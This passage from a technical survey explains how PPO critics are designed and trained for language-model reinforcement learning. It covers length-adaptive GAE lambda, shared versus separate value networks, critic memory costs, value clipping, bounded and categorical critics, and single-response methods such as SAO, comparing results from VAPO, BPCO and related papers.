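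The evidence for the remedies is uneven. After value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed, which supports the first diagnosis. The amount of pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect overfitting at 150.

The paper reports that a run without decoupled GAE scored 29.4% on AIME. This run's results match those of the run with a policy lambda of 1 on three of the four measures, so it apparently set both lambdas to 1 rather than 0.95. It therefore shows that the policy benefits from a lambda slightly below 1. The paper's runs don't isolate how much the critic benefits from a lambda of 1, because the only run with a critic lambda of 0.95 also lacked value pretraining.

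### Making lambda depend on length

In April 2025 an overlapping team at ByteDance proposed a second change. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept value pretraining and a critic lambda of 1, but chose the policy's lambda separately for each response. The sum of GAE's weights, $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\lambda)$, is a rough measure of how many tokens ahead the estimate looks before relying on the critic. At 0.95 that is 20 tokens, whether the response has 50 tokens or 10,000. VAPO makes the distance proportional to the response length $l$:

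$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With this rule, the first token's weight on the final reward approaches $\exp(-1/\alpha)$ rather than zero as responses get longer. The weight is $\lambda^{l-1}$, and its logarithm is $(l-1)\ln(1 - 1/(\alpha l))$. For large $l$, this is close to $-(l-1)/(\alpha l)$, which approaches $-1/\alpha$. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) derive the same limit in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They note that the formula works only when $\alpha l$ is greater than 1, and in their tests on control tasks they set lambda to 0 otherwise.

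| Alpha | Lambda at 1,000 tokens | Lambda at 10,000 tokens | First token's weight on the final reward, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.000045 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

VAPO used an alpha of 0.05, the top row, so the first tokens still received practically none of the final reward directly, but the reward counted over a longer distance. In a 10,000-token response, the reward has a weight of about 37% for a token 500 tokens from the end, compared with less than one part in 100 billion at a fixed lambda of 0.95. Earlier tokens depend on the critic, which has learned from the full reward. For responses shorter than 400 tokens, the rule gives a lambda below 0.95. This is intentional, as VAPO argues that noise is the larger problem in short responses and bias in long ones.

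Starting from the same Qwen2.5-32B base model, VAPO reached 60.4% on the 2024 AIME within 5,000 training steps, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60% to 61%. Ordinary PPO scored 5%, and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, had scored 50%. The team then removed one of VAPO's seven changes at a time:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Value pretraining | 11% |
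| Separate lambdas for policy and critic | 33% |
| Length-adaptive lambda | 45% |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46% |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 53% |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| Several responses per prompt | 55% |

The three largest losses came from removing changes to the critic or to GAE. The VAPO paper attributes the loss from removing separate lambdas to the decaying reward, so this ablation is better evidence for a critic lambda of 1 than the VC-PPO run with both lambdas apparently at 1. The individual losses add up to 123 points, but VAPO beats ordinary PPO by only 55, so the changes depend on one another and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The table also covers only one model and one 30-problem exam.

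Training the critic on the full reward has since become common, but researchers disagree about the policy's lambda. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) set it to 1 for their experiments at Mistral AI and advise against lower values in general because they bias training. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models use full returns, including the many methods without a critic. In the VC-PPO experiments, however, a policy lambda of 1 lowered the AIME score by about 12 points. Using a value very close to 1 instead of 1 may often make little difference. In control tasks scored from 0 to 1, Wei and colleagues found that PPO with lambda 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with an alpha of 1.5 at every batch size.

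*Trust the Critic More* (2026) takes the opposite position. Its method, AC2, treats a chunk of tokens as a single action and sets lambda to 0, so the critic's prediction after the chunk replaces the final reward in the advantage. The policy can then train on chunks sampled from saved partial responses, without finishing each response. However, AC2 needs complete responses to the same prompts and several passes over the training data to make the critic accurate enough. That is unrealistic when there is enough data to use each prompt only once.

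### Responses interrupted by tool calls

When an agent calls a tool, training excludes the returned text from the policy update, but ordinary GAE still steps through it token by token. The critic then has to predict values partway through a web page, and with lambda below 1, a long page reduces how much later temporal-difference errors count toward the advantage of the agent's query.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, skip these tokens. The one-step error for the last token of a tool call uses the critic's prediction at the first token the model writes afterward:

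$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{first token after the tool's output}) - V(\text{last token of the call}).$$

GAE then continues from that later token and applies a single factor of $\gamma\lambda$ for the whole gap. If the prediction is 0.4 at the end of a search query and 0.7 when the model starts writing again, the error is +0.3 whether the search returned ten tokens or 10,000.

Hou and colleagues say that this filters out the randomness of the tool's output, but it does so only partly, because the prediction after the gap still depends on what the tool returned. A good query that gets an unhelpful page still receives a negative error. The skip also makes no difference when lambda and the discount are both 1, since the predictions in between cancel. Hou and colleagues use the length-adaptive rule with an alpha of 1.5, which puts lambda close to 1 in long responses, so the skip may have only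 a modest effect.

No experiment in the paper tests the effect of the skip alone. The complete method, SAO, also changes clipping and critic training. It scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME with a Python tool, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the same clipping. Z.AI uses SAO, and therefore this estimator, in the training pipeline for GLM-5.2, a large open model.

Another approach treats each turn, meaning everything the model writes between two messages from the environment, as one action. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that mixing single-token steps with the large blocks of text that tools return makes it harder for the critic to learn accurate predictions. Their critic makes one prediction per turn, at the last token of the incoming message. The one-step error for a turn is the discounted prediction before the next turn minus the prediction before this one. For the final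 turn, it is the reward minus the last prediction. GAE combines these errors into one advantage per turn, which is applied to every token in that turn.

When each turn counts as one step, a discount and lambda below 1 become usable again. Li and colleagues found that a discount of 0.99 and a lambda of 0.9 worked well, which leaves the final reward with about 35% of its weight at the first of ten turns. For token-level PPO, they report that both must stay at 1, because even a slight reduction keeps the reward from reaching early tokens and makes training diverge. This does not hold in general, since VC-PPO worked on long responses with a policy lambda of 0.95, using a pretrained critic that had learned from full returns.

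The two versions were compared on WebShop, a simulated online store where the model must find and buy a described product, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The figures are average rewards.

| Task | Model | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | 0.54 | 0.55 |
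| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO did better in every case, but only the Sokoban gains are large. It also computes the probability ratio for a whole turn and clips the turn as a unit, which stops updates much more often than clipping single tokens. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of turn-level advantages from that of turn-level clipping.

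Hou and colleagues got the opposite result on mathematics with a Python tool. One turn-level version of their method averaged the critic's predictions within a turn, and the other used the prediction at the turn's last token. After 400 training steps, these versions scored 85.8% and 87.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 89.8% for the token-level version. On BeyondAIME, a harder test, the three versions scored 60.5%, 62.8% and 66.8%, in the same order.

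Turn length may explain some of the disagreement. A turn in WebShop ends in one search or click, while a turn in a mathematics problem can contain a long argument with both good and bad steps, all of which would share one advantage. The baselines also differ. Li and colleagues use the critic's prediction from before the model starts its turn. Both of Hou and colleagues' versions use predictions made during the turn, so the baseline depends on the action being evaluated, which can bias the gradient.

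## Shared or separate networks for policy and value

GAE needs a value prediction for every state, and PPO can produce it in two ways. In the shared design, one network takes the state as input and ends in two small output layers, a policy head for the action probabilities and a value head for the prediction. In the separate design, a second complete network, the critic, predicts the value.

Sharing saves memory and computation, because one pass through the network gives both outputs. It can also speed up learning. A network that has learned to locate the ball in Breakout can use that both to choose a move and to predict the score. The risk is that two training signals now change the same weights. With a shared network, PPO minimizes a combined loss,

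$$L = L_\text{policy} + c_v L_\text{value} - c_e H,$$

where $L_\text{policy}$ is the clipped objective with its sign reversed, $L_\text{value}$ is the critic's squared error, $H$ is the policy's entropy, and $c_v$ and $c_e$ are weights that someone has to choose.

With a value-loss coefficient $c_v$ of 1, a shared weight moves down if the policy loss pushes it up with a strength of 0.2 and the value loss pushes it down with a strength of 3. The weight moves up only if $c_v$ is below about 0.07, which may slow the critic's learning. The best $c_v$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the value gradient roughly 10 times as large but doesn't change the policy gradient when advantages are normalized.

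With separate networks, $c_v$ hardly matters, because Adam divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore varied it only for shared networks. In Baselines, however, a large critic error can still shrink the policy's gradient even when the networks are separate, because the code limits the combined size of their gradients.

### Robots and games

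Baselines uses a shared network for policy and value on Atari, and separate networks on simulated robots. The Atari network processes the screen with three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units, whose output feeds both the policy head and the value head. The value head adds 513 weights to a network of about 1.7 million, while a separate critic would nearly double the total. For simulated robots, the second network adds only a few thousand weights.

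Berner and colleagues used a shared network with 159 million parameters for OpenAI Five, and computed both the action probabilities and the value from the state of its memory layer. Dactyl had a separate critic, which received inputs that the policy did not.

For robots, the evidence favors separate networks. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that they did better on four of their five tasks. The policy and critic also worked best at different sizes, which a fully shared network does not allow. On the half-cheetah task, the best agents had 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy and 256 in the critic. The ICLR Blog Track post reports that separate networks were clearly better in simple control problems too, and suggests that competing objectives made the shared ones perform worse.

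Video games gave the opposite result. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) compared the two designs on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and found that sharing a network was critical. They suspect this is because the input is high-dimensional. A robot's state is a short list of numbers, but a network has to extract useful features from a game screen, and learning to predict the score helps it do so.

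Their method, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), keeps the shared features while avoiding most of the conflict. It trains separate policy and value networks with PPO, but the policy network also has a spare value head. After every 32 rounds of PPO, an auxiliary phase trains the policy network on

$$L_\text{joint} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(V_\text{spare}(s) - V_\text{target})^2\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(\pi_\text{old}, \pi_\theta)\right].$$

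The first term teaches the policy network features that help predict value. The second penalizes changes in the network's action probabilities since the start of the phase. PPG was more sample-efficient than PPO in nearly every game. Cobbe and colleagues had tuned the value-loss weight for PPO, so a badly chosen weight does not explain PPO's disadvantage.

Separation also lets the critic make more passes over the same data than the policy, whereas a conventional shared network has to use the same number for both. In PPG, one pass was close to optimal for the policy, while extra value training in the auxiliary phase helped up to about six passes.

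Two networks need about twice as many parameters, so Cobbe and colleagues also tried PPG with one. During the PPO rounds, they stopped the value gradient at the value head, so it changed the shared layers only in the auxiliary phase. The single network did almost as well as two. *DNA* (2022) later kept two networks and trained them in three phases, one for the policy, one for the critic and one to transfer features between them. All three phases used only the current batch of rollouts.

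### From a value head to a second language model

Ziegler and colleagues used the shared design for text. Their largest policy was a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, whose hidden state at each token has 1,280 numbers. A linear value head on that state needs only 1,281 weights, including a constant term.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own Transformer, the same size as the policy. This kept value updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training", and meant they could also initialize the critic from the reward model. In an ablation, they compared the two designs by the reward model's score during training, not by human judgment of the summaries. They conclude that separate networks clearly did better, but show the result only in a plot and don't state the size of the gap. They also don't say whether they initialized the separate critic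 in this test from the reward model, which could have contributed to its lead.

The explanation is plausible, because a bad update can do more damage to a pretrained policy than to a random one. A language model's output layer depends on pretrained features to assign sensible token probabilities. An untrained value head makes large errors, and correcting them in a shared network changes those features. Ratio clipping does not prevent this, since it limits only the policy term of the loss. The value term can keep changing token probabilities even after their ratios pass the clipping limit.

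One precaution in the shared design is to set the value head's weights to zero at the start. The head computes $V = w \cdot h + b$ from the hidden state $h$, so the gradients of the squared error are proportional to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \propto (V - V_\text{target})\, w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \propto (V - V_\text{target})\, h.$$

When $w$ is zero, the head can still learn, but no value gradient reaches the language model. The gradient enters the model gradually as $w$ grows. With the Adam optimizer and Ziegler and colleagues' learning rate of about 0.000014, each weight in the head can move by roughly 0.0014 in 100 steps. A zero head also predicts the same value for every state, so the first advantages come from the rewards and not from random predictions.

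Baselines lacks this precaution and initializes the value head with random weights 100 times as large in scale as the policy head's. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the scale of the initial weights mattered much less for the value head than for the policy head, but they tested this only with separate networks, where the value gradient cannot reach the policy.

### The memory cost of a second model

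A separate critic was almost free for Hopper, but not for a language model. During training, the hardware has to hold a model's gradients and Adam's two running averages as well as its weights. A common arrangement uses 16-bit numbers for computation and 32-bit numbers for the optimizer. For a critic with 7 billion parameters, it requires:

| Stored item | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
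| Weights for computation | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| All items | 16 | 112 GB |

The policy and the critic need 112 GB each. The reference policy and the reward model need only 14 GB each, because they do not train. The critic accounts for 112 of 252 GB, or 44%. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, neither frozen model is necessary and the critic's share rises to half. These totals leave out activations (the intermediate results of each pass) and the memory for generating text. A value head on the same policy, instead of a separate critic, would take less than 100 kilobytes.

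The critic can be a different size from the policy. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter critic for all its InstructGPT policies, including the 175-billion-parameter one. By the same calculation, that critic needed 96 GB of memory, while one as large as the biggest policy would have needed 2,800 GB. But many later methods, including VC-PPO, VAPO and SAO, kept separate critics, and *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes these as often as large as the policy.

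### Small critics

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest critic that would work for mathematical reasoning. They reasoned that a small language model could serve as the critic because it has already learned to represent text during pretraining, whereas critics for control tasks are trained from scratch. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic helped an 8-billion-parameter policy improve, but less than a critic of the policy's own size did.

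Averaging two small critics' predictions hardly helped at first. In control, such ensembles work because each critic starts from different random weights and makes different mistakes. Here both critics started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, so their predictions were nearly identical. Liu and colleagues then split the responses to each prompt between the critics, so that each trained on every prompt but only half of the responses, and the average became more useful. Adding a third or fourth critic helped little.

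A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic worked for an 8-billion-parameter policy but failed for a 14-billion-parameter one. For the larger policy, a single 4-billion-parameter critic worked, as did two 1.7-billion-parameter critics with the training responses divided between them. Two 4-billion-parameter critics did best, averaging about 3 points above GRPO across four mathematics benchmarks. Using small critics reduced peak memory by about 20% compared with ordinary PPO and saved about 20 seconds per training step.

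Liu and colleagues also report gains of more than 6% over ordinary PPO for a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3% for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter ones. These gains do not come from the small critics alone, because the full method also uses disagreement between the critics to change the policy's loss. It skips the policy update for the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most, and leaves the 20% on which they disagree most out of the entropy bonus. In a test that used each sample four times, skipping updates alone added about 6 points.

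Larger critics still produced better policies, and Liu and colleagues recommend using the largest one that fits in memory. Their method saves memory, but it needs several responses per prompt, as GRPO does, so it loses PPO's ability to learn from a single response. Using 32 responses per prompt worked well.

### A critic inside the policy

Other recent designs return to a shared network. *ADAPT* (2026) trains a multimodal language model to navigate industrial sites using sound and depth readings. Its value head reads the policy's hidden state, but the value gradient stops at the value head, as in the PPO rounds of single-network PPG. This fully protects the policy from the value gradient, but the value head has to use features that only the policy's training can change.

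SAPO lets the value gradient through. It does not even add a value head. A language model's last layer gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and Liang and colleagues reserve two tokens that the model can never write. The difference between their logits, $z_+ - z_-$, gives the value:

$$V(s) = R_\text{max}\, \frac{z_+(s) - z_-(s)}{\tau},$$

where $R_\text{max}$ is the scale of the rewards and $\tau$ is a constant. SAPO reads this value just before each of the model's turns and uses it for turn-level GAE. After the turn it reads the same two logits again, this time as an estimate of $Q(s,a)$. That second estimate does not enter the advantage, but training it improves the features behind the first. Without it, success on household tasks fell from 94.6% to 92.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 96.1% to 91.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

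Liang and colleagues compared SAPO with PPO and GRPO on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. PPO used the same turn-level GAE as SAPO but had a separate critic, so the comparison between those two mostly shows the effect of moving the critic into the policy. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | Model size | GRPO | PPO | SAPO |
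|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| ALFWorld | 14 billion | 83.8 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| WebShop | 14 billion | 77.2 | 84.8 | 84.4 |

The differences between SAPO and PPO are too small, given the variation between seeds, to show that either is better. SAPO used 15% to 36% less peak memory and took about 23% less time per iteration. The largest memory saving was for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, where the peak fell from 139.1 to 89.6 GB. This saving of 49.5 GB is about twice the 24 GB calculated above for a critic of that size, so activations and other working memory probably account for the rest.

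Value training could still interfere with the policy. The reward for success was 10, and SAPO divides the value targets by $R_\text{max}$ during training to keep them small. When Liang and colleagues trained on the undivided targets, ALFWorld success fell to 80.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 85.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one, the largest losses in their ablation. They suspect that large value predictions require large changes to the logits, and that these changes disturb the pretrained model. Larger targets also produce larger value gradients, so lowering the value-loss weight, which they set to 0.1 without tuning, might have prevented some of the damage.

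These results come from tasks with up to 50 turns, where predicting a value at each turn gives the critic many chances to distinguish good decisions from bad ones. On a mathematics problem answered in a single turn, SAPO would make only one value prediction before the answer and give every token the same advantage.

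## Initializing and training the value function

A separate critic keeps value gradients out of the policy's weights, but its errors still affect the policy through the advantages. Early RLHF systems took the critic's loss from Baselines and its initial weights from the reward model. By 2026 most new recipes used different initial weights and targets, although one part of the Baselines loss was still in use.

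### Clipping the value loss

Baselines limits how far the critic's prediction for a state can usefully move during training on one batch. If $V_\text{old}$ is the prediction before that training, the loss is

$$L = \max\left[(V - V_\text{target})^2,\ (V_\text{clip} - V_\text{target})^2\right], \qquad V_\text{clip} = V_\text{old} + \text{clip}(V - V_\text{old},\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon).$$

Suppose the critic predicted 0.3 for a state, the target is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The loss falls as the prediction rises to 0.5, then stays flat, so the gradient becomes zero before the prediction reaches the target. If the prediction has dropped instead, the unclipped term is larger and its gradient pushes the prediction back up.

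Clipping is harder to justify for the value function than for the policy. PPO's policy objective is reliable only near the policy that produced the data, but training the value function is an ordinary regression problem. In the robot studies by Engstrom, Andrychowicz and their colleagues, value clipping was unnecessary or harmful.

Value clipping carried over to RLHF code. Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work enables it by default and uses 0.2 for both the value and policy clip ranges. But the value limit is in units of reward, so 0.2 can be strict or loose depending on the scale of the rewards. Scores from the largest reward model in that reproduction had a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a value prediction could usefully move by only about a tenth of a standard deviation per batch.

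*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) still used the clipped loss, for models with up to 397 billion parameters, and cites Engstrom and colleagues' study for it. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, with a limit of 0.2. Neither paper's main experiments isolate the effect of clipping. With the small learning rates typical of language models, predictions may seldom change enough to reach the limit, in which case clipping would do little good or harm.

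### Starting from the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues initialized their critic as a copy of the reward model, and Hugging Face did the same. The choice seemed natural because, apart from the KL penalty, the only reward left at the end of a response is the reward model's score, so the two networks should have the same output there. According to Hugging Face, this initialization can greatly improve the policy's first gradients.

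Unfinished text is a problem because the reward model's loss depends only on its output at the end-of-sequence token, so training gives no meaning to its outputs at earlier tokens. Hugging Face found that these outputs were almost always negative for every policy and reward model it studied, even though it had shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

One summary in the paper ends with "leave me alone?". The reward model's output was −4.63 after "leave", −3.93 after "me", −1.83 after "alone", 0.24 after the question mark, and 0.65 for the finished summary. If a critic made these predictions, the question mark would have an advantage of 2.07 at lambda 0, probably just because it makes the text look complete. At lambda 1, the advantage is the final score minus the prediction before the token, so "me" would get 5.28 and the end-of-sequence token only 0.41.

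Starting the critic from the reward model worked well enough for summaries of about 50 tokens, perhaps because the critic could correct its predictions over a million training episodes. It failed for long reasoning, which is why VC-PPO pretrains the critic. When a program checks the answers, there may be no reward model to copy. The critic then typically starts from the policy's weights with a new value head. This avoids the false trend in a copied critic's predictions, but the new critic hasn't been trained on rewards at all.

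### Targets and explained variance

Unlike Monte Carlo targets, bootstrapped targets mix the observed reward with the critic's own later predictions. This can make a poor critic look excellent. The usual measure of a critic's fit is explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(V_\text{target} - V)}{\text{Var}(V_\text{target})}.$$

A perfect fit gives 1 and a constant prediction gives 0. A negative value means that the critic does worse than a constant.

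Suppose two long responses have the same length, and the critic predicts 0.9 throughout the one that fails and 0.1 throughout the one that succeeds. With lambda at 0.95, the targets for most tokens come almost entirely from those predictions, so they are about 0.9 and 0.1, and the explained variance is close to 1. Measured against the actual rewards of 0 and 1, the errors are −0.9 and +0.9, and the explained variance is 1 − 0.81/0.25, or −2.24. The critic scores the failed response above the successful one, and training on its own predictions would hardly correct this.

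Explained variance is an imperfect measure of a critic, even with Monte Carlo targets. Even a perfect critic cannot reach 1, because chance still affects the outcome of an unfinished response. Adding a constant to every prediction also leaves explained variance unchanged, although it shifts every advantage when lambda is 1.

### Bounded predictions and the choice of lambda

In August 2026, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* tested the parts of the critic's recipe one at a time. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve at least sometimes. A sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy on such a small set, so failure would point to an optimization problem rather than a weak model. Each run generated 1,024 responses per iteration for 1,500 iterations, or about 1,050 responses per problem.

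The starting point was the default PPO recipe in verl, an open-source training library, with lambda set to 1. The changes below are cumulative, except for the choice of lambda.

| Setting | Policy lambda | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default PPO | 1 | Training reward rises, then collapses |
| New clipping rule | 1 | Stable |
| Same | 0.99 | Unstable again |
| Predictions bounded to the reward range | 0.99 | Training reward approaches 1 |
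| Monte Carlo targets for the critic | 0.99 | More stable and faster |

Bootstrapping cannot explain the first collapse, because lambda was 1, which gives Monte Carlo targets. The researchers fixed the collapse without changing the critic, by replacing PPO's limit on the probability ratio with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability. They then lowered lambda to 0.99 so that the critic's errors would enter the advantages and any improvement to the critic would show up in the policy.

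An ordinary value head can output any number, and in this test its predictions left the range of possible rewards, 0 to 1. If the critic predicts 1.3 for a response that turns out to be correct, the advantage at lambda 1 is −0.3, and PPO makes the correct response less likely. The bounded version passes the head's output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V = R_\text{min} + (R_\text{max} - R_\text{min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

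With bounded predictions but bootstrapped targets, explained variance quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable, much as in the example of the two responses. Switching to Monte Carlo targets lowered explained variance to a believable level and improved the policy's training.

The final method, BPCO, also does not normalize the advantages. With this change, the researchers compared three choices of the policy's lambda. A fixed 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME, which was not part of training, fell after an early peak. A lambda of 1 avoided the decline but learned more slowly. VAPO's length-adaptive rule with an alpha of 0.4 gave the best compromise. In a long response, this rule gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token.

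Results from a test with about 1,050 attempts per problem may not generalize to ordinary training, where a critic sees each prompt a few times. For example, training the critic before the policy did not help in this test, although it had been crucial for VC-PPO and VAPO. The researchers therefore repeated some comparisons on 40,300 problems, with 15 iterations of critic warm-up. Removing the bound again slowed training and lowered AIME accuracy.

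They also trained two versions of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, comparing BPCO with a strong critic baseline that already used Monte Carlo targets and length-adaptive lambda. On one version, the baseline stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps, while BPCO ended with much higher accuracy. On that version, BPCO with one response per prompt also beat a critic-free method with 16 responses per prompt, and it matched that method on the other version. All methods used the same number of responses in total, but this comparison doesn't count the extra computation and memory the critic needs.

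### Flat, categorical and generative critics

Monte Carlo targets have a weakness of their own. Every token in a response gets the same target $R$, even if the response was going well until a mistake near the end. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, split the average squared error over a response of $T$ tokens into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - R)^2 = (\bar V - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - \bar V)^2,$$

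where $\bar V$ is the average prediction. The second part penalizes any variation within the response. With unlimited data this would not matter, because the true values still minimize the expected loss. In practice, the researchers estimated true values by sampling at least 128 continuations from each of many partial responses, and found that these values changed sharply where the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat.

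This problem is called value flattening. Training on neighboring tokens makes it worse because they share almost all their context and push the critic in almost the same direction. The proposed fix trains the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, plus a fourth near the end of long responses. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 37.6% to 45.6%, but an 8-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points. Three random positions did no better than ordinary PPO, so the spacing matters as well as the number.

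A categorical critic divides the range of rewards into bins and predicts a probability for each. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses 101 bins and spreads each target over neighboring bins. PPO uses the average of the predicted distribution as the value and is otherwise unchanged. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9% to 18.7%. Like BPCO's predictions, this critic's stay within the reward range. That does not explain the gain, because the predictions of a critic with only two bins also stay within the range, and it averaged 15.5%.

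Generative critics write out reasoning before giving a score. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single pass through a network may not be enough to compute a value. In the paper's tests, ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all predicted a fixed policy's success rate about equally well, whereas generative critics improved with size. However, Liu and colleagues had found that larger ordinary critics produced better policies, so size may still help critics that don't write out reasoning.

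In the full training runs, the generative critic rated each segment of a response from 0 to 10. The resulting policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, which uses an ordinary pretrained critic. However, each iteration required about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

### One response per prompt

GRPO cannot compute an advantage until every response in a group is complete. This wastes time when one attempt takes an agent a few minutes and another takes an hour, and the policy may have changed several times before the early attempts enter training. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues proposed SAO, which samples one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is available. Without a group, the baseline has to come from the critic, so most of the method aims to make the critic accurate.

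SAO starts the critic from large-scale value pretraining and uses Monte Carlo rewards as its targets. It updates the critic twice for every policy update, to help it keep up with the changing policy. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. In pilot runs, the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the excess came from these layers. SAO still trains the critic's mixture-of-experts layers, which process each token with a few of many small sub-networks.

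The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B with a Python tool.

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of each prompt's last eight rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

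Standard GRPO scored 84.2% on AIME, but its training collapsed after about 160 steps because of its clipping, so GRPO with SAO's clipping is the fairer comparison. SAO scored about 4 points higher than that version on each of four mathematics tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, SAO scored 29.8% and that version scored 27.0%. The second critic update helped on both tests in the table. Freezing attention made a large difference on AIME but almost none on BeyondAIME, so its benefit is less certain.

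The version without a critic hardly improved on the fine-tuned model. Averages of past rewards also adapt slowly. In a simulated writing task, Hou and colleagues twice changed which style earned a reward, and SAO recovered faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards.

Z.AI trained GLM-5.2 partly with SAO. The model has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token, so training a critic is practical at that scale. However, Hou and colleagues don't compare SAO with another method on GLM-5.2. They also call large-scale value pretraining essential but don't show a run without it.

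### Dependence on the pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so Bai and colleagues reproduced the method without it, calling their version LiSAO. They started the critic from the policy's weights and warmed it up for only ten steps. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps and averaged its accuracy over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams.

| Task | Training step | GRPO | LiSAO | Li2SAO |
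|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in one turn | 100 | 35.1 | 25.2 | 42.5 |
| Mathematics in one turn | 500 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | 100 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 52.2 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | 500 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 64.6 |

Without pretraining, the method fell well behind GRPO at first and then mostly or completely caught up. When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on one-turn problems and −5 with the tool, and it took another 20 to 26 steps to reach 0. Bai and colleagues blame this untrained critic for the slow start. Their explanation fits the tool task better because training accuracy there was behind from the beginning. On one-turn problems, training accuracy fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive.

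Li2SAO trains the policy with GRPO while the critic learns, sampling eight responses per prompt and using group-relative advantages. The critic's target is the reward minus the group's average, so the critic cannot reduce its loss just by learning which prompts are easy. An additional loss term trains it to rank correct responses above incorrect ones. Training switches permanently to one response per prompt once, for ten consecutive steps, the critic's explained variance is above 0.2 and it ranks more than 65% of pairs correctly. The switch happens at step 150 at the latest.

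Li2SAO scored highest at both stages on both tasks. At this scale, beating GRPO does not require a pretrained critic, although some substitute for one helps a great deal early on. Bai and colleagues could not compare their method with the original SAO critic, so the value of large-scale pretraining remains unmeasured.

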